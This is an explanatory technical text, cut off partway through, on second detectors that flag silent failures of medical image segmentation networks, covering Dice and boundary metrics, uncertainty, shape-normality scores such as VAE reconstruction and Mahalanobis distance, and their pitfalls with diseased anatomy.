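# Second detectors for silent failures in medical image analysis

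## What a silent failure is and what a second detector can do about it

Medical image segmentation means marking which parts of a scan belong to an organ, a tumour or another structure. An expert can take hours to mark a three-dimensional scan by hand, so hospitals and research groups often use a neural network, a program trained on examples. Other programs classify a whole image, for instance as cancer or no cancer. Both kinds of program give an answer for almost any input, and a wrong answer comes in the same format as a right one. A *silent failure* is a wrong result that reaches the next step with no warning. A *second detector* is a separate procedure that scores each result of the software (the *primary system*) for likely failure, so that a person can check the suspect cases.

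### One scan from the scanner to the report

A patient with memory complaints has an MRI scan of the brain, and the doctor wants to know the size of the hippocampus, a structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. The scanner produces a three-dimensional grid of brightness values. Each cell, called a voxel, is roughly a millimetre on each side in this scan.

The next step is preprocessing, which varies between programs. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) describe a typical sequence for brain scans in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*. They align each scan to a standard brain, correct gradual drifts in brightness caused by the magnet, remove the skull and rescale the remaining values. If the skull-stripping step cuts off a piece of brain, the network never receives it. A wrong orientation label can swap left and right. For this reason, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues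 (2026) audited the orientation, left-right labelling and brightness scale of all their scans in *IMPACT-Seg*, and excluded cases whose metadata they could not trust.

The network then marks the hippocampus. Another program counts the marked voxels, multiplies by the volume of one voxel and divides by the size of the skull cavity to get a hippocampal volume adjusted for head size. In Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, a classifier that used only hippocampal volume, age and sex scored an Alzheimer's patient higher than a healthy person in about 81% of random pairs.

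Suppose the network leaves out the front third of the hippocampus. The voxel count still runs without an error. The resulting volume is low, but no lower than in many patients with real shrinkage, so the report lists a reduced hippocampus. No step after the segmentation compares the marked region with the scan. Because the volume is plausible, nobody has a reason to check it, as someone probably would if it were zero.

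### Masks and how to compare them

The set of voxels that a segmentation assigns to a structure is its *mask*. A *reference mask* is one that experts drew or corrected and that everyone then treats as the truth. The usual measure of agreement between two masks A and B is the *Dice score*, twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

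The Dice score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical masks). If the reference mask of a hippocampus has 3,000 voxels and the network returns 2,100 voxels that all lie inside it, Dice is 2 × 2,100 / (3,000 + 2,100), or 0.82, and the measured volume is 30% too small. If the network instead returns 3,000 voxels, with 2,100 inside the reference and 900 outside, Dice drops to 0.70 but the measured volume is exactly right. A report of hippocampal volume would therefore be more accurate with the mask that has the lower Dice score.

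A second family of measures compares outlines. The *Hausdorff distance* is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other. A common variant, HD95, uses the 95th percentile of these distances instead, so that a few stray voxels do not determine the result.

Reference masks may be unreliable too. Experts follow different conventions about where the hippocampus ends. On one public collection of CT scans, Hémon and colleagues also found that a widely used program, TotalSegmentator, scored above 0.99 on 9.7% of the structures, while their own network never did. Perhaps some of those reference masks are unedited TotalSegmentator output, though Hémon and colleagues say they cannot establish this.

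### Why the primary system's own confidence is not enough

A segmentation network computes for each voxel a probability p that the voxel belongs to the structure. The obvious check is to see how far these probabilities are from 0 and 1. The standard measure is the entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at either end. If the network gives every voxel in the missing front third of the hippocampus a probability of 0.01, the entropy there is about 0.08. By this measure the network is nearly certain, and it is wrong.

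*Confidence is Not Reliability* (Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues, 2026) documented silent failures on brain tumour scans from 126 patients. The researchers ran each network 20 times per patient with random parts switched off (a technique called Monte Carlo dropout) and computed the entropy of the averaged probabilities. On the enhancing tumour, the part that takes up contrast agent and that doctors use to judge whether chemotherapy is working, a U-Net, a common type of network, reached an average Dice of only 0.714, with an average entropy of 0.054. Patients whose Dice error exceeded 40% had the same near-zero entropy as patients with good masks. On the same patients, the entropy of a different network, SegResNet, rose with the error. Over all voxels the two networks looked equally safe, because in both a random wrong voxel had higher entropy than a random correct one more than 97% of the time.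 Most of a brain scan is easy background, which raises that figure. The study covered two networks and one public dataset, so it shows that such confident errors happen but gives little idea how often.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *An Alarm System for Segmentation Algorithm Based on Shape Model*, observed that a well-trained network's uncertainty is concentrated along the edge of the predicted mask, and they give the example of a pancreas mask with a Dice of 0.47. Edges are ambiguous even for experts, so some uncertainty there is normal. A large organ has a long edge, so its mask has a lot of uncertainty even when the mask is good. A region the network misses entirely has no predicted edge and may have no uncertainty either.

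Hémon and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty inside each predicted structure could identify the bad ones, using their software that outlines 126 structures. In the extreme case, the network missed a structure entirely, leaving no predicted region over which to average uncertainty. This made 75 failures of one network and 88 of another undetectable by this method. These were a few per cent of all their failures, but missing a whole structure is a serious error. A simple rule that flags every expected structure with no voxels would catch them, provided one knows that the scan covers that part of the body. For the structures that their 3D network found on MRI, entropy ranked a failed structure above a good one in only 60% of random pairs, compared with 85% for ranking by predicted size alone. Entropy reached 83% with their other network, so its usefulness depends heavily on the network.

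Other evidence suggests that uncertainty can reveal silent failures. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) combined several networks that look for tumours in whole-body scans. Uncertainty was concentrated at the edges of lesions the networks had found, as usual, but rose across the whole of lesions they had missed or falsely detected. Each network still gave its own output high confidence, so only the disagreement between networks was useful for finding errors. Methods that compare several runs can also miss errors. In eye images, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found bright reflections that the network labelled as blood vessels with high probability, and neither dropout nor a comparison of rotated and flipped copies of the image caught them reliably.

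### Unusual input, wrong result, abnormal patient

Second detectors often measure something other than what their builders intended. A scan can be unlike the training data, the mask can be wrong, or the patient can be ill, and any of these can be true without the others.

A network can segment an unusual scan well. The clearest example comes from Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*. They trained a prostate segmentation network on scans from one hospital, which had used a receiver coil on the body surface, and applied it to scans from other sites. Three of those sites had used a coil inside the rectum, which changes how the image looks. The average Dice was 0.93 at the original hospital and 0.89, 0.63 and 0.18 at these three sites. An alarm for unfamiliar scans should go off at all three, and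 at the first it would send a dozen mostly good masks to a radiologist. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, note that every scan from a new hospital is technically an *out-of-distribution case*, an input unlike the training data, but only some of them will fail.

Segmentation can also fail on cases that resemble the training data. Zenk and colleagues split a collection of kidney tumour scans at random into training and test cases, so the two groups did not differ systematically. Enough of the test cases were still hard to segment to make the collection useful for testing failure detection.

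A shrunken hippocampus in someone with Alzheimer's disease is abnormal anatomy. But if the network learned from such patients and outlines the structure correctly, the input and the result are both fine, and a detector that raises an alarm has found the disease rather than a failure. Scores based on whether a predicted organ has a normal shape are especially prone to this mistake. Healthy patients can also have bad scans. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues used scans of healthy volunteers who deliberately nodded in the scanner. The uncertainty of their combined software rose moderately with the damage to the image (rank correlation 0.30 to 0.36). But that dataset has no reference masks, so this result is about image quality and doesn't show whether the masks were wrong.

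The three are confused partly because they often occur together. When Joham and colleagues trained a hippocampus network on healthy people and applied it to elderly people and Alzheimer's patients, average Dice fell from 0.90 to 0.55. The patients were ill, the scans were unlike the training data and the masks were poor, though some of the drop may come from different drawing conventions in the two datasets. Testing a detector only on data like these can't show which of the three it detects. Getting better at detecting one also may not help with another. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine confidence scores for programs that classify medical images, using six datasets. None consistently beat the simplest score, the network's own output probability, at finding wrong answers on familiar data, and scores that were better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs were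 not necessarily better at this task.

An alarm for unusual input is still useful. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) includes among its targets images unrelated to the task and kinds of patient missing from the training data because of biased selection. A photograph of the wrong body part has no correct answer, so the system should not give an answer.

### What a detector takes as input

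The practical way to sort second detectors is by the information they use, because a hospital can run a detector only if it has access to that information. Commercial software often returns only a mask.

| Input | Example | Access needed | Built-in weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | Distance of the scan from a set of familiar scans | The scan and a set of familiar scans | Gives a good and a bad mask of the same scan the same score |
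| Mask only | Score for how normal the predicted shape is | The mask and a set of correct masks | Cannot notice a normal shape in the wrong place on the image |
| Image and mask | Transfer of the mask to reference scans with known masks; a network that predicts the Dice score | Scan and mask, plus reference cases or scored examples | The comparison step can itself fail silently |
| Outputs of several models | Average Dice score between their masks | Several masks for each scan | Errors that all the models make |
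| Internals of the primary system | Entropy; distance between internal features | Voxel probabilities, intermediate values or the network itself | Confident errors; often closed to outside users |

On the prostate scans, Joham and colleagues found the weakness listed in the first row. Features of the whole image captured what a hospital's scans look like but did poorly at picking out the bad masks within a hospital. Results improved once the team concentrated the features on the region under the mask.

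Access is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. A hospital that cannot open its primary system can still buy or download other programs and compare their masks, though it must run them all. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues did this with three hippocampus programs, but they had to make small changes to the code to get voxel probabilities as well as masks. A closed product would not allow such changes. Many detectors also need a *reference set*, a collection of correct cases that defines what normal looks like. Joham and colleagues used the primary system's training data, which a buyer will rarely have. In principle, other well-segmented cases would do, but they did not test that.

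A detector of this kind produces a score, whatever its input. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that such scores do not specify how much of an image a reviewer should see or what share of the errors would then go unseen.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Tuning or testing a detector requires a list of the cases it should flag, which depends on how failure is defined. Zenk and colleagues note that segmentation has no universal definition of failure. Unlike a classification label, which is either right or wrong, a segmentation mask is nearly always slightly wrong.

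The most common choice is a cut-off on the Dice score. Hémon and colleagues counted a structure as failed below 0.7, and Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues used 0.82 for the hippocampus. A cut-off labels each case as a failure or not, which makes it easy to state the share of failures that a detector flags (its *recall*) and the share of flagged cases that are failures (its *precision*). But Dice depends on size. Shifting a cube ten voxels wide by one voxel gives a Dice score of 0.90, while the same shift gives 0.67 for a cube three voxels wide, a failure under the 0.7 rule. One cut-off for many structures will therefore fill the list of failures with small ones. Agreement between experts gives a rough ceiling for the cut-off. Hémon and colleagues measured an average Dice of 0.847 between two observers who had independently outlined the stomach and bowel on ten scans, so a cut-off of 0.85 there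 would fail a typical expert.

A cut-off on a boundary distance such as HD95 suits uses where a local error matters, such as planning radiotherapy. A thin spur of mask that runs two centimetres from the liver into a neighbouring organ hardly changes the Dice score. However, HD95 is undefined when the mask is empty, and it ignores volume. The choice of rule also changes how good a detector appears. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues used both rules and tuned the alarm separately for each. The detector that used variance between programs as its score caught 83% of the failures under the Dice rule and 55.6% under a rule that counted HD95 above 2.5 mm as a failure. With entropy as the score, it caught 91.7% and 88.9%. Someone who had tested only the Dice rule might have thought the two scores performed fairly similarly.

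Zenk and colleagues prefer to treat the error as continuous, usually as 1 minus Dice, rather than apply a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.82 treats masks at 0.81 and 0.20 as equally bad and a mask at 0.83 as fine, which discards most of the information in the score. They accept a cut-off where the application has a natural one, but for many datasets nobody has measured how far experts disagree. A continuous error suits comparisons between detectors, but in an average, ten masks that are each worse by 0.05 count as much as one that is worse by 0.5, and a surgeon would not consider these equivalent.

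Defining failure by its clinical consequence comes closest to what the mask is for. An expert could grade each mask by the risk of using it, as Zenk and colleagues suggest, or one could measure the error in the quantity that goes into the report. For the hippocampus that quantity is volume, and by that measure the earlier mask with a Dice of 0.82 is a serious failure, while the one with 0.70 is harmless. In the tumour study by Wong and colleagues, the U-Net had a respectable Dice of 0.885 on the whole tumour, but the problem was confined to the part that guides treatment. Such a definition takes expert time and applies to only one use, since a mask with the right volume in the wrong place doesn't help someone planning an operation.

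For a single, known use, the clinical definition seems worth the effort, and a Dice or distance cut-off seems a reasonable substitute only after a check that it picks out roughly the same cases. Storing the Dice score, boundary distance and volume error of every test case takes little effort and allows the list of failures to be revised if the use changes.

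## Scoring whether a predicted organ shape is normal

When software returns only a mask, the mask's shape is the most obvious thing to check. A healthy pancreas looks much the same from person to person, even in scans from different machines that vary in brightness and sharpness. A program can therefore compare a predicted mask with a reference set of correct masks and return a *normality score*, which measures how closely the mask resembles them. The approach assumes that bad masks have bad shapes, so how well it works depends on how often that is true for the organ being scanned.

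### Rebuilding the mask

Liu and colleagues introduced the best-documented detector of this kind in 2019, for the pancreas on CT. It uses a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), in which an encoder network compresses the input to a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder network rebuilds the input from that code. They trained it only on reference masks, without bad masks or scans. The code is too short to describe every possible shape, so the decoder can produce only shapes like those in the training set. If a predicted mask lacks the tail of the pancreas, the decoder tends to return something closer to a whole pancreas, which overlaps poorly with the predicted mask.

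The procedure has four steps:

1. Resample all masks to voxels one millimetre on each side, cut out a cube centred on the organ and rescale it to 128 × 128 × 128 voxels.
2. Train the VAE to rebuild the reference masks, with small random shifts and rotations of up to 10 degrees for variety.
3. Prepare the primary system's mask in the same way, pass it through the VAE and compute a score S.
4. Convert S to a predicted Dice score with a straight line, aS + b, and raise the alarm if the prediction is too low.

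The score is

$$S(Y) = \text{Dice}(Y, Y') - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,1)\big),$$

where Y is the mask and Y′ the rebuilt mask. For each mask, the encoder outputs a normal distribution over codes, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this distribution is from the standard normal distribution, which serves as the template for a typical code. Liu and colleagues set the weight λ to 1/32 because the KL term is much larger than a Dice score.

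The formula comes from the theory of VAEs. If P(Y) is the probability of a mask among correct masks and z is its code, then

$$\log P(Y) \ge E[\log P(Y|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z|Y)\,\|\,P(z)\big),$$

where Q is the encoder's distribution and P(z) the template. Training pushes up the right-hand side for correct masks, so afterwards it can serve as an estimate of how probable a new mask is. Liu and colleagues put the Dice score in place of the first term. Strictly speaking, S is then no longer a bound on the probability, but a higher S should still mean a more typical mask.

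The KL term had little relation to the true Dice score. The encoder often gave a badly shaped mask an ordinary code, from which the decoder built an ordinary pancreas. That pancreas overlapped poorly with the bad mask, so the first term alone was enough to detect the failure. The detector could probably omit the KL term from its score, although the VAE still needs it during training.

Liu and colleagues call the overlap between a mask and its rebuilt version the "fake Dice". In their example, a pancreas mask had a true Dice and a fake Dice of 0.47, but the two aren't usually this close. Even correct masks overlapped with their rebuilt versions by only 0.76 on average, because the code can't hold fine detail, and the straight line corrects for this shortfall.

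Fitting the line requires predicted masks with known Dice scores, including some bad masks. The training scans have reference masks, but a network segments its own training scans much better than new ones, so almost all of its predicted masks would be good. Liu and colleagues therefore split the training scans in half, trained one copy of the segmentation network on each half, and had each copy segment the other half. Training a separate copy for each left-out scan would have been more accurate but too slow. Each copy had only half the usual training data and was presumably a little worse than the real system, which helps by producing more bad masks for the fit.

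### The pancreas tests

Liu and colleagues trained the segmentation network and the VAE on three quarters of the NIH collection, which has 82 abdominal CT scans of people without pancreatic cancer or major abdominal disease. They tested on the remaining quarter, on 281 scans from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon (MSD), many from patients with pancreatic tumours, and on 30 scans from Synapse, from patients with colorectal cancer or a hernia. For comparison, they predicted the Dice score from the segmentation network's uncertainty, using two published methods and the same line-fitting procedure. Errors in the table are in Dice points, each worth 0.01.

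| | NIH | MSD | Synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true Dice | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| VAE alarm: mean absolute error | 2.89 | 8.14 | 4.93 |
| VAE alarm: Pearson correlation with true Dice | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Uncertainty methods: mean absolute error | 3.51 and 4.07 | 11.86 and 12.68 | 9.45 and 9.77 |
| Uncertainty methods: Pearson correlation | 0.82 and 0.82 | 0.71 and 0.70 | 0.73 and 0.75 |

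On the NIH scans, the uncertainty methods matched the VAE's correlation to within 0.01, a difference too small to matter with only about 20 test scans. The VAE was clearly better on the other two collections, MSD and Synapse, as expected if organ shapes carry over between hospitals better than a network's uncertainty does. However, part of that gap comes from the straight-line fit. Rank correlation, which only reflects whether the cases are in the right order, was 0.78 on MSD and 0.80 to 0.81 on Synapse for the uncertainty methods, against 0.85 and 0.86 for the VAE. A hospital that only wants to sort cases from worst to best would therefore gain less from the VAE than the table suggests.

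An error of 8 points is also large if the alarm depends on a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.70, a mask with a true Dice of 0.65 could easily get a predicted Dice of 0.73 and pass.

The length of the latent code makes a large difference. With 2 numbers, the VAE rebuilt even correct masks with a Dice of 0.54, so ordinary differences between patients looked like errors, and the mean error on MSD was 14.86 points. The error was 9.83 with 16 numbers, 8.14 with 128 and 8.42 with 1,024. The VAE with 1,024 numbers rebuilt correct masks best, at 0.80, but it could probably also rebuild some of the faults in bad masks. With 10,000 numbers, the output was almost a copy of the input. A perfect copy has a Dice of 1 whether the mask is good or bad, so the score carries no information about quality. Liu and colleagues compared the code lengths on the same test scans that they used for the final results, so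 the figures for 128 may slightly understate its error. The gap between 128 and 1,024 is under a point on each collection, and avoiding the extremes probably matters more than the exact number.

They also applied the same VAE and line to three other segmentation networks without refitting. The errors were 2.57 to 5.35 points on NIH and 9.34 to 10.02 on MSD. Two of these networks have identical MSD results in all four measures, which looks like a copying mistake. The general result is still useful for a hospital whose vendor replaces the primary system.

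### Measuring the shape with a few numbers

Joham and colleagues compute a normality score without a neural network, by measuring each mask's geometry and calculating how unusual the combination of measurements is. They first measure 14 standard three-dimensional shape features, such as sphericity, flatness and maximum diameter, on every reference mask. They drop features that hardly vary and features with heavy tails, where extreme values occur much more often than in a bell curve. Then they repeatedly remove the most correlated feature until no two remaining features have a correlation above 0.90 or below −0.90. This left 6 features for the prostate and 11 for the hippocampus. The selection uses only the reference set, so it needs no examples of failures and no scans from the hospital where the detector will run.

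Each mask is now a short list of numbers **e**. The score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* from the average of the reference set,

$$D^2 = (\mathbf{e}-\boldsymbol\mu)^\top \boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf{e}-\boldsymbol\mu),$$

where **μ** is the average and **Σ** the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

Take an invented example with two features, the volume and the length of an organ, and suppose that their correlation ρ in the reference set is 0.6. If a mask deviates from the average by a standard deviations in volume and b in length, the formula becomes

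$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

A mask at (+2, +2) is bulky and long, and its squared distance is (4 − 4.8 + 4) / 0.64 = 5. A mask at (+2, −2) is bulky but short, and its squared distance is (4 + 4.8 + 4) / 0.64 = 20. Without the correlation, both would score 8. If the two features follow a bell curve, about 8% of correct masks have a squared distance above 5, but only one in 22,000 is above 20. So the first mask passes as a large organ, while the second looks like an error even though its individual measurements are no more extreme.

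Removing highly correlated features helps keep this formula from giving a large distance to a mask whose measurements are close to average. If two features had a correlation of 0.99, a mask at (+0.5, −0.5) would have a squared distance of 50. At a correlation of 0.90, its squared distance would be 5.

The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate from a small reference set. Joham and colleagues had 30 prostates from which to estimate the 21 separate numbers in a covariance matrix for 6 features. Noise in such estimates makes some combinations of features seem rarer than they are. The standard remedy they use, *Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage*, replaces the estimated matrix with a weighted average of that matrix and a simpler one, in which all features have the same variance and no correlation. A formula sets the weight from the data. In the invented example, a weight of 0.2 on the simpler matrix would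 reduce the correlation from 0.6 to 0.48 and change the two squared distances from 5 and 20 to 5.4 and 15.4.

In their tests on the prostate and hippocampus, this score performed nearly as well as methods that take much more work to run. But the reference masks come from experts, while the masks it scores come from a network. If the network draws smoother surfaces than people do, even correct predictions will be some distance from the average.

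A neural network may add little to such measurements. In *Knowledge-based quality assurance of a comprehensive set of organ at risk contours*, Brooks, Tryggestad and colleagues (2024) compared three normality scores for 42 head and neck organs, which clinicians outline before radiotherapy to limit the dose to them. All three scores used the same measurements of shape, position and CT brightness. One score was the most extreme single measurement, in standard deviations. The others were the Mahalanobis distance and the error of a small autoencoder that reconstructed the measurements. In random pairs of one faulty and one correct outline, the simplest score rated the faulty one as more abnormal 92.2% of the time, compared with 93.9% for each of the other two. These differences mean little because the test set had only 37 faulty outlines, which a medical physicist made to imitate common clinical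 errors.

The Mahalanobis distance works best if the features form a single cloud with no long tails. An *isolation forest* doesn't need this assumption. It makes random cuts through the reference data until each case is separated from the rest, and cases that are separated after few cuts are unusual. Deshpande, Rahman and colleagues fitted one to the outlines of real breasts on mammograms, using how sharply each outline turns along its length (*Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts*, 2025). They wanted to find anatomically unrealistic images among computer-generated mammograms, but the same method should work on masks.

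### Predicting the Dice score from the mask

With enough examples of bad masks, one can also train a network to predict the Dice score without first defining what is normal. *Robust machine learning segmentation for large-scale analysis of heterogeneous clinical brain MRI* (Billot, Magdamo and colleagues, 2023) describes SynthSeg+, a program that divides a brain scan into 31 structures and includes such a network. The network takes only the finished segmentation as input, not the scan, and predicts a Dice score for each of ten regions, including the cortex, thalamus and hippocampus. A region fails if its predicted score is below 0.65.

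To get bad masks for training, the team took real scans, distorted them, added noise, lowered the resolution, and ran the segmentation network on the results. When discussing another part of SynthSeg+, they explain that artificially damaging masks, such as by shaving off or thickening the edges, doesn't accurately capture a real network's errors. Marcianò, Chaptoukaev and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs*, instead damage correct masks directly, because a detector trained on one network's errors may miss another's. The better method probably depends on the use. If the primary system is fixed, its own errors are more relevant examples, but the detector may then need retraining when that system changes.

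Billot and colleagues tested the module on 594 hospital scans, using a neuroanatomist's visual judgment as the ground truth. The module rejected a scan if any of the ten regions scored below 0.65. They report a sensitivity of 0.999, a specificity of 0.906 and an accuracy of 0.981. The neuroanatomist had rejected 18.2% of the segmentations, and the accuracy fits this rate only if "sensitivity" refers to the good segmentations and "specificity" to the failures. If so, the module accepted nearly every good segmentation and caught about nine in ten of the bad ones. Most of the bad ones were probably easy to catch, because the researchers had added 94 nearly unusable scans, some of which showed the wrong organ or only part of the brain. Without those scans, the failure rate was only 4.9%.

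Billot and colleagues also ran the VAE method of Liu and colleagues on the same scans. It caught the same share of failures as the SynthSeg+ module and accepted 98.2% of the good segmentations, and the overall difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. In the pancreas study, by contrast, a network that predicted the Dice score directly from the mask did badly, and on the NIH scans its predictions had a slightly negative correlation with the true scores. Billot and colleagues suggest that VAEs smooth whole-brain segmentations too much. The supply of training examples may be just as important, since the pancreas network had about 60 training scans, while the SynthSeg+ module got freshly damaged scans throughout training.

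Scoring each region separately lets a study keep the usable parts of a scan. When Billot and colleagues used 14,752 scans to measure how brain volumes change with age, they discarded individual regions instead of whole scans, which left between 12,954 and 13,357 measurements per region.

Galati and Zuluaga (2021), in *Efficient Model Monitoring for Quality Control in Cardiac Image Segmentation*, also rebuilt masks, but without fitting a line. They trained an ordinary autoencoder on reference masks of the heart's two main chambers and its muscle, slice by slice. At test time, they used the rebuilt mask in place of a reference mask and computed the Dice score and Hausdorff distance between it and the prediction. They flagged a result as suspicious if this Dice score was below 0.5 or the distance was above 50 mm. Marking the pixels where the two masks differ also shows the reviewer where to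 look.

Galati and Zuluaga applied the method to the masks of six segmentation programs on 50 test cases from a public competition. The competition's own scoring had returned an error in 16 cases, and the detector flagged all 16. In 15 of these, both the Dice score and the distance were zero, which can happen only when one of the two masks is empty. Counting voxels would probably have caught them too. In the remaining case, the Dice score of 0.81 looked fine, and only the distance of 105 mm revealed the error. The estimated distances also ranked five of the programs correctly in five out of six comparisons, with one swap in the sixth, but they were too small, often by about half. Galati and Zuluaga acknowledge that the method is poor at judging small errors. In one mask of the right chamber, for example, it estimated a Dice score of 0.75 when the true score was 0.89.

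This method did less well when Marcianò and colleagues, including Zuluaga, retested it on artificially damaged masks from 12 datasets covering seven organs. The average correlation between estimated and true Dice was only 0.21, compared with 0.62 for a VAE detector they rebuilt from its published description, and 0.77 and 0.89 for two methods that also read the image. Marcianò and colleagues explain that a very poor mask lies so far from anything in the reference set that the nearest normal shape may be nothing like the patient's organ. The type of damage probably matters too. Some masks were damaged by removing or adding an outer layer, and a liver mask that is too thin all round still has the shape of a liver. The code may also be too large. Galati and Zuluaga use 1,600 numbers for a single slice, whereas Liu and colleagues used 128 for a whole pancreas, so the autoencoder could be copying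 some of the faults.

### Wrong masks with a normal shape

The VAE procedure cuts out a cube centred on the predicted mask, which discards the mask's position. If a network outlines a pancreas-shaped piece of bowel five centimetres too low, the VAE gets the same input as if the mask were in the right place and returns the same score. The shape features of Joham and colleagues also miss this error, because moving a mask doesn't change its volume, sphericity or diameter. Mirroring a mask doesn't change these features either, so swapping the left and right labels has no effect on the score.

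Other structures can serve as landmarks for checking an organ's position. *Rule-based outlier detection of AI-generated anatomy segmentations* (Krishnaswamy, Thiriveedhi and colleagues, 2024) checked whether the centre of each paired organ was on the correct side of the body, using TotalSegmentator masks for more than 125,000 chest CT scans. Brooks and colleagues measured each organ's position relative to the brainstem, and the gaps and overlaps between neighbouring organs. *SHAPE* (2026) adds the directions between the centres of organs to a shape score for each organ, and *OpenBrain* (2026) uses the share of labelled voxels outside the brain. The quality module of SynthSeg+ receives all the structures in one segmentation, so it has access to their relative positions. Landmarks can also be wrong, and an error in the brainstem mask would make every other organ seem out of place.

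Detectors that work on single slices also lack information about each slice's height in the body. This matters because a small patch of liver is normal near the top or bottom of the organ but suspicious in the middle. When Marcianò and colleagues added each slice's relative height to their detector, which did not use the image, its correlation with the true Dice score on liver MRI rose from 0.66 to 0.85.

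A mask can also be in roughly the right place but include the wrong tissue. *Machine Learning for Large-Scale Quality Control of 3D Shape Models in Neuroimaging* (2017) tested a shape-only detector on deep brain structures. The detector did not generalize to new data for the thalamus, where the software's most common error was to include part of the neighbouring fluid-filled ventricle. The difference in brightness on the scan helps a human rater judge such a mask, but the shape features contain no brightness information. Krishnaswamy and colleagues show a similar case, in which part of a vertebra was apparently labelled as the twelfth rib and passed all their checks. These checks covered the side of the body, the mask's volume, whether it was in one piece and whether it reached the edge of the scan.

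Disease can reverse the ranking. Suppose a tumour grows out of the side of a kidney and the task is to outline the kidney together with the tumour. A mask that leaves out the tumour has a normal kidney shape and scores well, while one that includes it has a large lump and scores badly. The detector would then send the correct mask to a radiologist and let the wrong one through. No cut-off can fix this, because the wrong mask scores better than the correct one.

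Some segmentation programs already force their output into a normal shape. The method in *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (2020) replaces each anatomically impossible heart mask with a similar possible one. On 2,000 ultrasound images, this left no impossible masks. The masks may still be inaccurate, but a shape score will detect few of those errors. It is worth checking whether the primary system includes such a step before buying or building a shape detector.

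Tumours have no typical shape. Liu and colleagues retrained their detector on MSD scans with separate masks for the pancreas and its tumour. The average error was 6.03 points for the pancreas and 20.21 for the tumour. The segmentation network's Dice on the tumours averaged only 0.35 and was zero in many cases, which a detector can hardly infer from the masks alone. Still, the predicted and true scores for tumours correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.15 for the better of the two uncertainty methods. Some of this correlation may come from the pancreas mask, which the VAE received together with the tumour mask. Such a score might be good enough to decide which tumour masks to review first, but not to accept any of them without review.

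### Correct masks with an unusual shape

A normality score measures how rare a shape is, and illness, surgery and old age all produce rare shapes. *Kidney segmentation in neck-to-knee body MRI of 40,000 UK Biobank participants* (2020) warns that a low automatic rating can mean an anomaly as well as a failure, and that a high rating doesn't guarantee a correct result.

Even a simple rule can reject healthy anatomy. Krishnaswamy and colleagues set a minimum volume of 5 mL for every structure, but they give the same figure as the average volume of the adrenal gland, so a perfect mask of a slightly smaller than average gland fails. False alarms also add up when a detector checks many organs. With the Mahalanobis distance and the additional checks, Brooks and colleagues caught 33 of the 37 faulty outlines and passed 90.7% of the good ones. At that rate, a patient with all 42 organs outlined correctly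 would trigger about four false alarms.

A broader reference set can prevent false alarms on diseased organs, but it can also hide segmentation failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy hippocampi have an average volume of 3.0 mL and a standard deviation of 0.3 mL. A correct mask of a shrunken 2.1 mL hippocampus is 3 standard deviations below the average and sets off the alarm. If the reference set also includes an equal number of Alzheimer's patients with an average of 2.4 mL and the same spread, the combined average is 2.7 mL and the standard deviation is 0.42 mL. The same mask is then only 1.4 standard deviations below the average and no longer sets off the alarm. However, a mask that misses roughly the front third of a healthy 3.0 mL hippocampus has about the same volume, so it goes undetected too. A broader reference set therefore needs features that distinguish disease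 from error. Length might do so, if the shrunken hippocampus keeps most of its length and the truncated one doesn't.

Brooks and colleagues included patients who had already had surgery in their reference set, since such patients are common in radiotherapy. They removed outlines with any measurement extremely far from the median, because a few extreme cases can widen the range that counts as normal. This excluded at most 3.6% of the outlines for any organ. The training data for SynthSeg+ combined young, healthy adults with older people and patients, many of whom had severe shrinkage. Billot and colleagues expected this to make the program more robust, but left measuring its performance on particular diseases to future work.

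A single average is a poor summary if the unusual shapes form their own group. In most cross-sections of the heart the muscle forms a closed ring, but near the top it can be open, like a C. The average of rings and Cs is a shape that hardly any patient has, yet it would be the most normal shape by Mahalanobis distance. *Anatomically-Informed Deep Learning on Contrast-Enhanced Cardiac MRI for Scar Segmentation* (2020) describes the latent codes of correct masks with six overlapping clusters instead of one, so C shapes can also count as normal.

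Another option is to use a separate reference set for each data source. *OpenBrain* computes the normal range of each structure's volume within each source, so a collection of elderly patients doesn't look abnormal next to a collection of students. This fails if the primary system makes the same mistake on every scan from one source. For example, if it underestimates the volume of every hippocampus from one scanner, the normal range for that scanner also shifts down, and none of the errors stands out.

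## Checking the predicted outline against the image

A mask can have the normal shape of a pancreas but lie on a loop of bowel, and the scan under it may also be normal. Only the combination is wrong, so a program must check the mask against the scan to detect the error.

If x is the scan and y the mask, the probability of finding the two together is

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\,|\,x).$$

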